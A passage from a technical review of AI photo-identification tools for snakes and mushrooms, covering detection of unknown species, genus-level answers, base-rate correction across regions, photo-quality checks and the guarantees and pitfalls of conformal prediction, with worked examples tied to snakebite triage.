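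Chen and colleagues also checked that the detector was using the moth and not the background. On a set of Central American photos, masking the moth cut the AUROC from 80.0% to 46.6%, which is no better than guessing, while masking the background cut it only to 76.0%.

Some methods train on extra photos of things the model isn't supposed to name, so that it learns to reject them. With other moths as the extra photos, the AUROC for local Central American moths was 90.1%, compared with 85.3% with pictures of everyday objects and animals. For unknown species that weren't moths, the everyday pictures worked better, at 93.9% against 91.3%. A snake identification tool trained with extra photos of only everyday objects may therefore be poor at rejecting snake species it wasn't trained on.

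The method in *CUBE* uses the extra species more precisely. Besides its normal raw score $z_c$, each known species gets an "exit" score $e_c$, and the two together give the chance that a photo resembling species $c$ belongs to something else:

$$\pi_c = \frac{e^{e_c}}{e^{z_c} + e^{e_c}}$$

During training, each extra moth raises the exit scores of only the known moths it most resembles. In a snake tool, krait photos could train the wolf snake's exit even if the tool never named kraits. This method and some further checks produced the 95.8% for local moths. The same network reached 92.9% without any extra species, so the gain was useful but modest.

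Lang and colleagues tried to weaken the familiarity trap by penalising features that reveal a bird's genus, family or order, so that the network would rely on details specific to each species. The AUROC for detecting same-genus birds rose from 68.0% to 69.9%, but detection of more distant species got worse.

### Mushrooms that turn up a year later

Mushroom records provide a more natural test than hiding species, because each year people record species that were missing from earlier photos. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2022*, by Picek, Šulc and colleagues, describes a competition built around this problem. The training data held 295,938 photos of 1,604 species, and the test used observations from 2021. In 2024, Chiu and colleagues used a later version of the data, in which the newer photos covered 2,713 species. At least 1,109 of those were missing from the training data, and all of these missing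 species shared the label "unknown".

Teams handled the "unknown" label in different ways. Gao, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Closed-Set Training Generalize to Open-Set Recognition?*, trained an ordinary classifier, then decided whether each photo showed an unknown species by comparing it with a prototype for each known species. Chiu and colleagues mixed some of the "unknown" photos into the training data. The photos they set aside for their own tests came from the same year's collection and probably showed many of the same "unknown" species, so a model could do well on them by learning those species as one extra class and still fail on the species that turn up next year.

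FungiTastic, the Danish collection built by Picek and colleagues, splits its data by year. The training data end with 2021, and the open-set test includes species that first appear in 2023. The best AUROC was 83.9%, and the best true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate was 36.9%. If the known species are the positives, as is common in this field, the second figure means that the detector accepts 95% of known mushrooms but rejects only 36.9% of new ones. In a set of 1,000 photos, 100 of them showing unknown species, 63 of those 100 would pass as known. If the unknown species are the positives, only five would pass, but the tool would flag 568 of the 900 known mushrooms. Either result would be poor for a forager's tool.

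No detector is best everywhere. This table gives AUROCs from *Open-Insect*, for local moths, and from FungiTastic, which used two different networks, BEiT and DINOv2:

| Test | Highest probability | Highest raw score | Energy | Distance to centres | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths, north-eastern North America | 86.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| Moths, Central America | 86.7% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 82.1% | 81.9% |
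| Danish fungi, BEiT | 79.8% | 83.9% | – | 73.9% | – |
| Danish fungi, DINOv2 | 82.4% | 74.5% | – | 69.2% | – |

The highest softmax probability detects unfamiliar species surprisingly well, given how easily it fails in the cobra example. This is probably because a moth species missing from the training data often resembles several known moths, so the probability is split among them. The raw score can be better or much worse, depending on the network, so a developer has to test several detectors on the actual model and on the kind of animal it will be used for.

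### Does a better model notice more?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a classifier that names known species or objects more accurately also tends to be better at detecting unknown ones. When they improved a classifier's accuracy on known classes and used its highest raw score to detect unknown ones, it matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks.

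The moth results fit this pattern. One detector, FDBD, measures how far a photo's features are from the boundaries between species. FDBD reached an AUROC of 86.0% on local unknown moths with Chen and colleagues' network, which named about 85% of known Central American moths correctly. It reached 92.7% with Tan and colleagues' network, which named 93.7% correctly. The more accurate network improved detection by more than most new detectors have.

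The link doesn't always hold, though. As Lang and colleagues increased their penalty on shared features, detection of same-genus birds improved while accuracy on known birds fell. The correlation also doesn't guarantee that a particular model is safe. Manna and colleagues' Indian network labelled 96.7% of its test photos correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how often it detects snakes outside its training data.

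Biology foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to their own tasks, are the obvious candidates for a better network. The BioCLIP models learn to match photos with the names of species and the groups they belong to. According to *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), the first BioCLIP learned from images of more than 454,000 taxa (species or other named groups), and BioCLIP 2 improved on its classification results by 18.1%. BioCLIP 2 covers more than 800,000 species, according to *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026).

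Starting from BioCLIP did help with moths. Chen and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on general photos, and left out any unknown species that BioCLIP had been trained on. With the highest softmax probability as the detector, the AUROC on local moths rose from 85.0% to 90.2%, and accuracy on known moths rose from 83.6% to 91.1%.

*Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built on BioCLIP 2. The detector produces one set of probabilities from the distances to the class centres and another from an ordinary classifier, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unknown animal. It barely improved the AUROC for a model of African animals, from 93.1% with the highest softmax probability to 93.4%, but raised it from 91.2% to 95.4% for a model of Swedish animals.

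These results are less relevant to snakebite than they look. The Swedish model put all snakes into one class, and the unknown animals included zebras and giraffes. BioCLIP 2's training data almost certainly included zebras, even if the training data for the small classifier on top did not.

A tool with a long list of species still needs a detector, because a model that matches photos with names picks the best match from whatever list it gets. *TerraIncognita* (2025) likewise notes that huge training sets do not make vision-language models open-set. Models can also be unreliable on species they do cover. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), BioCLIP 2 named the correct species for only 54.5% of the photos, though it named the correct phylum, a very broad group, for 92.5%.

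### Answering with a genus or family

That difference suggests giving a broader name when the species is uncertain, such as the genus or the family, which is a group of related genera. The probability of a group $G$ is the sum for the species in it:

$$P(G) = \sum_{i \in G} p_i$$

The tool starts with the most likely species. If that species' probability is below the required threshold, the tool moves up to the genus, then the family and so on, and gives the first name that reaches the threshold. For example, if a model gives two krait species 50% and 42% and a wolf snake 8%, and the tool requires 90%, it answers "krait" because the two krait species add up to 92%.

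iNaturalist and Seek both work roughly like this. When iNaturalist's model is unsure of the species, the app can suggest a genus or family with a list of candidate species below it. Seek's camera view moves down the ranks as the user points the phone, and gives a species name only when the model is confident enough. A user with a poor view of a snake may get no further than "snakes". For a nature lover this is a partial success, and it encourages them to take a better photo. Someone who has just been bitten by the snake shouldn't follow that encouragement.

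Separate models for each rank seem unnecessary. Lang and colleagues found that training a model on species and then converting its answers to genus or family was more accurate at those ranks than training models on them directly. Adding up the probabilities of all the species in a genus was no more accurate than taking the genus of the most probable species, but the tool can use the sum as a measure of its confidence in the genus.

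Backing off works well for an unseen species if its relatives are in the training data. The model may split its probability for an unseen krait among the kraits it knows, and "krait" is then the right answer. But if the training data includes no kraits, the model may split the probability among several wolf snakes. The tool will then answer "wolf snake" with high confidence, which is falsely reassuring. An open-set detector therefore still has to check the photo before the tool adds up the species probabilities.

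### When is a genus enough?

Whether a broader name is useful depends on the decision that follows:

| Answer | Enough for | Not enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Krait (genus *Bungarus*) | Going to hospital and watching for late paralysis | Choosing between antivenoms for single krait species |
| Viper (family Viperidae), in South Asia | Going to hospital and testing whether the blood clots | Knowing whether Indian antivenom will work |
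| Elapid (family Elapidae), in Australia | Going to hospital | Telling a taipan from a bandy-bandy, which poses little danger to people |
| Colubrid (family Colubridae), in Africa | Very little | Ruling out the boomslang, which can kill |
| *Amanita* (a genus of mushrooms) | Not eating the mushroom | Telling a death cap from the edible Caesar's mushroom |

Colubrids are the most dangerous case. Most of them are harmless, so a developer might label the whole family "harmless", and a boomslang would get the same label. A tool should give each group the warning for its most dangerous local member, even if that member is rare. For *Amanita*, this means treating every mushroom in the genus as deadly.

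Experts also use genus as a shortcut for classifying new species. Durso, Ruiz de Castañeda and colleagues (2021), in *Citizen science and online data*, started with WHO's list of medically important snakes and added newly described species whose genus consists of such snakes. This gave them 566 species, though they acknowledged that not all of them cause many serious bites. The shortcut errs towards caution, and it works because they applied it only to genera known to be dangerous.

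Biologists group species into families by ancestry, but an antivenom may cover only some species in a family, and may also cover species from other families. Suppose a tool gives a photo from Sri Lanka a 40% chance of being a Russell's viper, 35% a hump-nosed pit viper, 15% a saw-scaled viper, 4% a common krait and 6% a harmless snake. The family-level answer is "viper", at 90%. But Indian antivenom doesn't cover the hump-nosed pit viper, and it does cover the krait, which isn't a viper. The chance that the antivenom covers this snake is therefore 40 + 15 + 4 = 59%.

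A hospital tool could add up probabilities by antivenom as well as by family. In this example, it could report "dangerous, probably a viper, and possibly one that the antivenom doesn't cover". That would be more useful than "viper" or "unknown", although clinicians would still decide whether to give antivenom based on the patient's signs.

### Could a developer train on every species?

Snake identification tools can't avoid the problem of unknown species by training on every species, because there aren't enough photos. Durso and colleagues searched 11 online sources, private collections and scientific papers, and by early 2021 had found 725,565 photos. They found no photos of 781 of the world's 3,879 snake species, or about one in five.

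| Photos found | Snake species | Of which medically important |
|---|---|---|
| None | 781 | 29 |
| 1 | 379 | 43 |
| 2–10 | 1,027 | 113 |
| 11–100 | 1,089 | 228 |
| More than 100 | 603 | 153 |

Of the 566 medically important species, 185 (33%) had ten photos or fewer, while 12 species had more than 10,000 each. The collection has surely grown since then, but more photos of common snakes don't fill these gaps. Indonesia had 102 species without a photo. One Indonesian snake, *Brachyorrhos albus*, has had a scientific name since 1758, but the researchers couldn't find a picture of a live one.

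The list of species also keeps growing. Biologists have described an average of 33 new snake species a year this century, some by splitting a known species in two. The gaps are larger in other groups. Chen and colleagues report that only 65% of the more than two million species in the Catalogue of Life have any record in GBIF, a global database of sightings and specimens.

A tool can have a few photos of a species and still often fail to identify it. FungiTastic includes 2,427 mushroom species with fewer than five training observations each. The best method that Picek and colleagues tried ranked the right one first only 21.8% of the time, compared with about 70% on the main collection. Traore, Hervet and Couturier (2025), in *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification*, averaged BioCLIP's features for each of these rare species and compared new photos with the averages.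 The right species was among the top five for 60% of the photos in one test set and 55% in another. That could help a mycologist decide what to check, but it isn't accurate enough to judge whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

Adding species to the list of possible names is still worthwhile where the photos are good enough, because it leaves fewer unknown species for the detector to catch. Species with only a few photos can instead be used to train the model to reject unknowns. Chen and colleagues used 20 photos for each of their extra moth species, and found that spreading the same number of photos over more species improved the detection of local unknowns. Even a few photos of a rare krait might therefore help a model avoid calling it a wolf snake, although they would be too few for the model to learn to name it. If a species has no photos, a tool has to rely on detectors trained on that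 species' relatives.

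## What happens when the region or the photo differs from the training data?

A tool can misidentify even a species with thousands of training photos if the user's region or photo is unlike those in the training data. Researchers call any such difference distribution shift. The mix of species may change, as when a model trained on hikers' photos is given photos of snakes that have bitten farm workers. The pictures themselves may also change, as when someone with shaking hands photographs a half-crushed snake at night. A formula can correct only for the change in the mix of species.

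### The same photo in a different clinic

Suppose 20% of a model's training photos show venomous snakes, and the model gives a new photo a 2% chance of showing one. The photo comes from a clinic where 60% of biting snakes are venomous. The rescaling already used for two look-alike snakes replaces the training mix behind that 2% with the clinic's own mix. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for class $i$, $t_i$ is the class's share of the training photos and $c_i$ is its share of the clinic's cases, the corrected probability is

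$$p_i' = \frac{p_i \, c_i / t_i}{\sum_j p_j \, c_j / t_j}$$

For this photo, the two terms are

$$\text{venomous: } 0.02 \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 0.06, \qquad \text{harmless: } 0.98 \times \frac{0.4}{0.8} = 0.49$$

and 0.06 divided by their sum, 0.55, is about 11%. For a family with a costly journey and a referral threshold of 5%, the correction changes the advice from staying at home to going to hospital. The same photo gives very different risks in different places:

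| Venomous share of the cases received | Corrected risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 20% (as in training) | 2% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 90% | 42% |

The right share of venomous snakes depends on who uses the tool and where they live. India's health ministry attributes about 30% of bites to venomous snakes. The Ramathibodi Poison Center in Bangkok receives about 1,500 snakebite calls a year, more than half of them about venomous species (Root, 2026, *As the world warms, the risk of snakebites is rising*). But many of those callers are doctors seeking treatment advice, who probably call more often about serious bites. A hiking app in Thailand would need a much lower share.

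The correction assumes that each class looks the same in both places. This is risky for a class like "venomous", which can contain different species in each place. If the venomous snakes in training were mostly rattlesnakes and the clinic's are mostly kraits, the class looks different even if each species looks the same. Correcting each species separately and then adding up the probabilities of the venomous ones avoids this problem, but it requires a local share for every species.

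The correction can't fix poor calibration either. If an overconfident network outputs 0.1% when it should output 2%, the corrected risk is 0.6% instead of 11%.

A clinic without good records can estimate its share of venomous snakes from the tool's own answers. Suppose earlier tests showed that the tool flags 90% of venomous snakes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and it now flags 58% of the clinic's photos. If $s$ is the true share of venomous snakes, then

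$$0.9s + 0.1(1-s) = 0.58$$

which gives $s$ = 60%. This works only if the photos are as good as the ones in the earlier tests. If blur means that the tool now catches only 70% of venomous snakes, it will flag 46% of the photos, and the same equation will give a share of 45%. The clinic would then set its base rate too low because its photos got worse. Some conformal prediction methods use the same ratios of local to training shares as weights, and they need the same assumption.

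### How models do on unfamiliar photos

Most published accuracies were measured on photos much like the training photos. For example, Bolon and colleagues reported 96.0% accuracy for 772 species, but the test photos came from iNaturalist, one of two platforms that supplied 87% of the training photos.

On those photos, the model did well even with look-alikes. Bolon and colleagues found that it never confused a krait with a wolf snake, although it mixed up some species within each group. In southern Nepal, more than 91% of community members confused the two groups. The model also separated African vipers from their milder or harmless look-alikes without error. But many of these species had few test photos, and several had too few training photos to be in the model.

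The model scored above 90% in 88% of countries, with lows of 36% in Martinique and 40% in Haiti. A high country score isn't evidence that the model works on photos from that country, because the researchers averaged the model's worldwide scores for the species that live there. A cobra found in ten African countries adds the same score to all ten, wherever people took the test photos. The averages also leave out species the model didn't cover, and it covered only 34% of the species in the average African country.

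*Supervised Learning Computer Vision Benchmark for Snake Species Identification From Photographs* reports lower accuracy on harder photos. The researchers trained an algorithm on 82,601 photos of 45 species, nearly all North American. It correctly identified the snake in 87% of photos held back from the training collection and 84% of newer iNaturalist photos. Accuracy fell to about 72% on 248 photos from private individuals, many chosen because the snake was blurred, small or partly hidden. Snake enthusiasts and experts did slightly better on these photos, with an F1 score of 0.79 against the algorithm's 0.73, but they also knew where each photo came from.

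In 78% of the species pairs the algorithm confused on the hard photos, it more often chose the species with more training photos. It misidentified a third of smooth greensnakes as rough greensnakes, which had more than twice as many training photos, and never made the opposite mistake. People confused the two species about equally in both directions.

The model may also have relied on backgrounds. It labelled 14% of gopher snakes in the newer iNaturalist photos as rosy boas, which look quite different but live in the same desert. The researchers suspect that people photograph both species against similar ground. A model that relies on the ground could easily fail on a photo of a snake on a hospital floor.

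### The Taiwanese chatbot

Chuang and Chang (2025), in *Enhancing Fine-Grained Medical Image Classification Accuracy Via Test-Time Object Detection*, tested a model that sorts photos of Taiwan's snakes into ten venomous groups and "others". The model ran in a chatbot on LINE, a messaging app. It correctly classified 95.6% of 2,400 validation photos, which came from the same public collections as the training photos. Accuracy fell to 83.3% on 2,400 new photos, 730 from chatbot users and 1,670 from Facebook groups.

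They blame rare colour variants, such as blue forms of a green pit viper, and snakes that filled only a small part of the picture. They addressed the second problem without retraining the model. A separate program, OWLv2, searched each photo for "snake" and cropped the photo to the area it found, and the model classified only that area. Accuracy rose to 89.8%.

Cropping a photo before shrinking it keeps more detail when the snake is small. If the snake spans a tenth of a photo 4,000 pixels wide, shrinking the whole photo to the model's 224 pixels leaves about 22 pixels of snake. Cropping first gives the program 400 pixels of snake to shrink, so the snake can fill all 224.

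Even when people drew the crop boxes by hand, accuracy reached only 90.3%, so poor framing explains a little over half of the original drop. The mix of snakes had also changed, which cropping can't correct. "Others" made up 26% of the validation photos but 56% of the new ones. A base-rate correction might have recovered some of the remaining lost accuracy.

Cropping also lowered the model's accuracy on the validation photos from 95.6% to about 93%. Chuang and Chang give a validation accuracy of 96.3% after cropping, but they got it with a different cropping method, which scored only 73.3% on the new photos. They also compared 13 detection programs on the same new photos and reported the best result, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on another set. Experts had removed any photo they couldn't identify, so the test left out the cases where the tool most needed to abstain.

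### Models for India, Morocco and the world

The Indian model by Manna and colleagues comes closest to a test on real bites. They got most of their photos from patients or relatives who came to an emergency department in Karnataka, and added their own photos of snakes brought to the hospital, roadkill and snakes from field expeditions. The 96.7% accuracy they report is for all these photos together, so it isn't clear how well the model did on the ones from patients and relatives. All the photos came through one institution, and the researchers warn that cobras vary a good deal in colour and pattern across India.

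*Deep Learning-Based Snake Species Identification for Enhanced Snakebite Management* (Iguernane, Ouzziki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for all 26 snake species in Morocco. Its dataset contains 3,922 photos that herpetologists took in the wild. A network trained on these alone was 92.2% accurate, and training it first on the worldwide photos that Bolon and colleagues used raised this to 94%. The model has the advantage of covering every native species, but a herpetologist's photos are very different from a bite victim's, and the researchers list poor photos and photos without a snake as unsolved problems.

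The newest worldwide model is less accurate than the older one because its task is harder. Theera-Ampornpunt, Treepong and Buaphet (2026), in *Deep Learning for Snake Species Identification to Support Snakebite Treatment*, trained six networks on 1,599 species. The best correctly identified 66.1% of photos from the image alone and 81.7% when also given the country. It runs offline on a 2021 smartphone in about one second.

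| Model | Classes | Test photos | Accuracy | Tested on bite photos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolon and colleagues | 772 species | 23,673 from iNaturalist | 96.0% | No |
| 2021 benchmark | 45 species | 248 difficult photos | About 72% | No |
| Chuang and Chang | 11 groups | 2,400 from chatbot users and Facebook | 83.3%, or 89.8% with cropping | Not separately |
| Manna and colleagues | Venomous or not | 214 from mixed sources | 96.7% | Partly |
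| Iguernane and colleagues | 26 species | About 780 by herpetologists | 94% | No |
| Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues | 1,599 species | About 14,800 curated photos | 81.7% | No |

These accuracies can't rank the models, since choosing between two labels is far easier than choosing among 1,599.

### What the country adds

Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues account for the country with the same correction that turned 2% into 11%, using each species' share of the photos from that country as the local share. Averaged over the six networks, this fixed about 170 wrong answers per 1,000 photos and made about four right answers wrong. It helped more than any other change they tried.

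That is probably close to the best case, because the researchers took their species counts from the training photos and the test photos had a similar mix. The counts also reflect how often people photograph each species rather than how often it bites. Kraits may cause many bites but appear in few hobbyists' pictures, so the counts would make the tool less likely to identify a snake as a krait. The formula can use better local figures directly.

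A country filter is a simpler method. Zou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022*, chose the model's highest-ranked species that had been recorded at the location, which raised macro F1 from 64.3% to 69.1%. In Bolon and colleagues' tests, a filter raised the average country score from 91.3% to 94.2%, while weighting by photo counts lowered it to 90.0%.

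Zou and colleagues also corrected for how common each species was in the training data, which raised macro F1 from 74.2% to 78.6% in another comparison. Their correction boosts rare species, which suits a competition that counts every species equally. A clinic should instead correct towards the mix of snakes it sees, where species that were rare in training may also be rare.

### Snakes that aren't supposed to be there

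*The Clinical Phenotype of Green Pit Viper (Trimeresurus spp.) Envenomation*, a review of published cases, includes one from the United States in which an Asian pit viper bit its private keeper. Suppose a network assigns a photo of such a snake 96% for green pit viper and 4% for the rough greensnake, a harmless American species. A filter for species found in the United States would remove the viper, and rescaling would raise the greensnake from 4% to 100%, falsely reassuring the user even though the network had identified the snake correctly.

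Bolon and colleagues kept photos of captive snakes in their training data, partly because these snakes bite people and sometimes escape and establish wild populations. Their country filter then removes from the answer any of those species that aren't on the list of native snakes.

One remedy is to add a small constant to every species' count, known as Laplace smoothing, so that no species has a share of exactly zero. Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues suggest it for incomplete records but didn't use it in their tests. Suppose the pit viper makes up 0.1% of photos worldwide and, after smoothing, 0.001% of American ones, while the greensnake makes up 0.5% and 2%. The correction gives

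$$\text{viper: } 0.96 \times \frac{0.001}{0.1} = 0.0096, \qquad \text{greensnake: } 0.04 \times \frac{2}{0.5} = 0.16$$

The greensnake still ranks first, but the viper ends up at 5.7%, far above the 0.5% threshold for releasing a patient, so the tool would refer the case.

A tool that keeps a strict filter can instead add up the probability the filter removes. If most of that probability belonged to dangerous species, as the 96% did here, the tool should abstain or warn the user. It could also ask whether the snake might be someone's pet.

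In a country with few contributors, a species list based on photos may leave out native snakes too, and a tool that filters strictly by that list will never name them. A checklist compiled by herpetologists, such as the one Bolon and colleagues used, is safer for deciding which species to exclude.

Even a good list goes out of date as species move. Pintor, Kanankege and colleagues (2026) modelled the ranges of all medically important venomous snakes in *Climate change induced complex shifts in snake distributions expose people to snakebite*. According to Bangor University's *Risk of snakebites increasing as reptiles adapt to changing world*, they found that many species are likely to move as the climate changes, and that more people in some regions could be exposed to bites. Mongabay India (2025) reports a separate modelling study of the four snakes covered by India's standard antivenom,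 in which the risk of bites rises in northern and north-eastern states. These are projections, so they don't show that a particular snake has already moved.

If a snake spread from one Indian state to another, a filter for the whole country would still include it, but a filter for the new state could hide it. More precise filters rule out more look-alikes but need more frequent updates. A sensible compromise would be to remove distant harmless species freely and keep dangerous ones from neighbouring regions.

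### Is the photo good enough?

Before naming a snake, a tool can check whether the photo contains one. Without this check, a closed-set classifier will assign a species even to a photo of a garden hose. The detector in the Taiwanese chatbot found a snake in 95.4% of the new photos. In the other 111, it found none, which is an obvious reason to abstain, but the program classified the whole picture anyway.

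Those 111 photos contained snakes that experts could identify, so the message should be "I can't find the snake in this photo". "No snake found" could sound reassuring, and one of the consumer apps that Hosemann and colleagues tested missed some dangerous snakes this way.

The tool should next check whether the snake is large and sharp enough in the photo. Fine detail matters: Theera-Ampornpunt and colleagues found that reducing the input from 448 to 224 pixels across raised the error rate by 56%. The tool should measure the snake in the original file, before any shrinking. If a messaging app has reduced a 4,000-pixel photo to 800 pixels, a snake that fills a tenth of the width is only 80 pixels wide, and enlarging the crop adds no detail. The tool should also measure sharpness inside the crop, because a camera may focus on the grass and blur the snake.

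A sharp photo may not show the body part needed to tell two species apart. The 2021 benchmark gives several examples. The two greensnakes differ in whether their scales have ridges and in the number of scale rows, and these differences may be visible only at close range. Some water snakes are hard to tell apart without seeing the belly or the rear of the body. In a photo taken after a bite, the snake's head may be missing because someone has crushed it.

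Checking whether a photo shows the right body part is harder than checking for blur, because the right part depends on which species the tool is trying to tell apart. The tool would have to find its leading candidates, look up the feature that distinguishes them, and check whether the photo shows it. None of the six models in the table does this. The benchmark's researchers suggest dividing the image into head, body and tail as a next step, which would partly address the problem.

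When a photo fails a check, the tool should be more reluctant to name a harmless species than a dangerous one. If a blurred photo seems to show a raised hood, the tool can still warn that the snake may be a cobra. If it seems to show a wolf snake, the tool should abstain, because the blur may hide the detail that distinguishes it from a krait. People also did better than the algorithm on poor photos in the benchmark. Users of the Taiwanese chatbot can consult venomous-snake experts through it, according to Chang Gung Memorial Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence*.

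### Another photo, or no answer?

Someone with a mushroom on a kitchen table can easily and safely take another photo. The tool can ask for pictures of the gills, the base of the stem and a cut surface, and abstain if the pictures still aren't good enough. Asking for another photo is riskier with a snake, because the snake may still be close enough to bite, and a patient may already have venom in their body.

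None of the six studies in the table tested a request for a second photo, so its benefit and danger are unknown. The earlier release example gives a rough limit on the acceptable risk. It assigned 5 units of harm to an unnecessary referral and 1,000 to a missed envenoming, so a second photo of a harmless snake can prevent at most 5 units. If going back to the snake carries more than a 1 in 200 chance of a bite that injects venom, the expected harm is greater than the most the photo could prevent. This calculation leaves out the delay, which matters most for patients who need antivenom.

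The possible saving is larger for a family with an expensive journey. But official advice is to go to hospital after a suspected bite whatever the photo shows, so a second photo is useful only for informing the hospital, for example by suggesting that the snake was a krait and the patient should stay longer. That benefit doesn't justify approaching a live snake or delaying departure.

When someone has been bitten and the photo is unusable, the tool should immediately abstain and tell them to go to hospital. It can then ask for other pictures or video already on someone's phone, which a companion can send during the journey. If someone has brought a dead snake, hospital staff can photograph it properly, as Manna and colleagues did, while others examine the patient. The tool should not ask a user who hasn't been bitten for anything that requires moving closer, since leaving the snake alone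 is safe whatever its species.

When a tool receives several photos, it should combine them instead of waiting for one that passes. Suppose each photo of a dangerous snake has a 1% chance of producing a confident "harmless", and the errors are independent. If a user takes five photos while trying to get an answer, the chance of at least one false "harmless" is nearly 5%. In practice the errors won't be independent. A blue pit viper missing from the training photos will look just as unfamiliar in the fifth picture as in the first, so five matching answers are weaker evidence than five independent ones would be.

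Developers could measure some of this without taking new photos of snakes. The competition data that Zou and colleagues used contain 318,532 photos from 187,129 sightings, which means many sightings include more than one photo of the same animal. Comparing the answers from one photo with those from two or three would show how often another photo corrects a mistake, at least for hobbyists' photos.

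## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Unlike the thresholds discussed so far, conformal prediction doesn't require the model's percentages to be accurate. The tool returns a list of candidate species, called a prediction set, instead of a single name. The list is built to contain the true species with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The developer sets the length of the lists by checking the model against photos of known species, so even an overconfident model can reach 99%. But the 99% is an average over many photos, and it holds only if the new photos are like the ones used in the check.

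### How to build the list

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It requires a trained model and $n$ labelled calibration photos, which were not used to train the model.

1. For each calibration photo, subtract the model's probability for the true species from 1. The result is the photo's score, and a high score means the model did badly.
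2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score whose rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new photo, list every species $i$ for which $1 - p_i \le \hat q$.

Suppose there are 999 calibration photos and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.997, the tool lists every species with a probability of at least 0.3%. The cutoff is this low because the list must include the true species even for most of the photos the model gets badly wrong.

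To see where the 99% comes from, add the new photo's score for its true species to the 999 others. If nothing sets the new photo apart, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The list includes the true species whenever that rank is 990 or lower, which has a probability of 990/1,000. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives this argument for any $n$ and $\alpha$. If no two scores are tied, the guarantee is

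$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{true species is on the list}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a poor model needs longer lists to reach the same coverage. If the scores were random noise, a list with 99% coverage would contain about 764 of the 772 species in Bolon and colleagues' model.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 1,000 photos wouldn't change the probabilities. Photos that hobbyists upload to iNaturalist aren't exchangeable with photos of snakes that have just bitten someone. Calibration photos also need a known species. A clinic that calibrates a tool on identifiable photos leaves out the hardest ones, as the Taiwanese chatbot test did, so the tool's coverage across all patients is probably lower than the target.

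### From a list to an action

With the 0.3% cutoff, the three example photos used earlier to compare decision rules would get these lists:

| Model's probabilities | List | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Two harmless wolf snakes, 50% and 49.8%; krait, 0.2% | Both wolf snakes | Possibly reassure, if the risk is low enough |
| Wolf snake, 97%; krait, cobra and viper, 1% each | All four | Refer as possibly dangerous |
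| Cobra, 55%; krait, 45% | Cobra and krait | Refer as dangerous, and check that the antivenom covers both |
| No species reaches 0.3% | Empty | Abstain and refer |

Empty lists will almost never occur at this cutoff. The probabilities add up to one, so at least one species reaches 0.3% unless the model covers more than 333 species and spreads its probability almost evenly over them. Empty lists are more common at a lower coverage target, but they are ambiguous. An accurate model might then have a cutoff of 60%, and the photo of the two wolf snakes would get an empty list even though both species are familiar. An empty list is more informative when the score measures how closely a photo resembles the examples of each species. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes one such algorithm, BCOPS, which abstains when a new case resembles none of the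 known classes.

Prediction sets may too often mix harmless and dangerous species. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested prediction sets on photos of seven skin conditions. When they sorted the conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets contained both kinds and were of little use to a doctor. A snake tool that sorts its candidates into harmless and dangerous could easily have the same problem and refer nearly everyone.

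### Why an all-harmless list doesn't mean a 1% risk

Suppose a tool with 99% coverage receives 1,000 photos, and 400 of them get a list of only harmless species. The true species will be missing from about ten of the 1,000 lists. If all ten are dangerous snakes with all-harmless lists, the risk for a patient with such a list is 10 in 400, or 2.5%. If only 100 photos get an all-harmless list, it could be 10%. In general,

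$$P(\text{dangerous, given an all-harmless list}) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\text{share of photos with an all-harmless list}}$$

The true risk may be much lower, because some of the ten missing species will be harmless or will have a dangerous look-alike on the list. But the guarantee doesn't rule out the worst case. To keep the risk below the 0.5% threshold from the release example when 40% of lists contain only harmless species, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.2%.

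Mehrtens and colleagues give an extreme example with two possible labels and a 90% target. A tool could list both labels for 90% of images and a single, wrong label for the other 10%. It would meet its target, although every definite answer it gave was wrong. When the researchers ran tests, single-label lists were more accurate than average, but the researchers attribute this to the network's own confidence and recommend methods designed for abstention instead. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that people often mistakenly apply the coverage guarantee to a specific list. Nobody can guarantee coverage for each photo without further assumptions about the data.

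The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration photos a developer might have drawn, but a real tool has only one set. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports calibrating a classifier of tissue images many times with a 90% target. With ten calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. The theory predicts almost the same rate. With ten images the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten come from the lowest 85% of possible scores, which has a probability of $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%. The problem disappeared with 200 images.

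A 99% target needs more photos than that. Even with 999 photos, about one calibration in 20 would leave the tool with an error rate above 1.6%. A clinic that calibrates its tool once keeps the resulting error rate until someone recalibrates it.

### The 99-photo limit

Average coverage can be high even when the tool misses one species every time. If 1% of the photos show kraits and the tool never lists kraits, but it lists the correct species for every other photo, coverage is exactly 99%.

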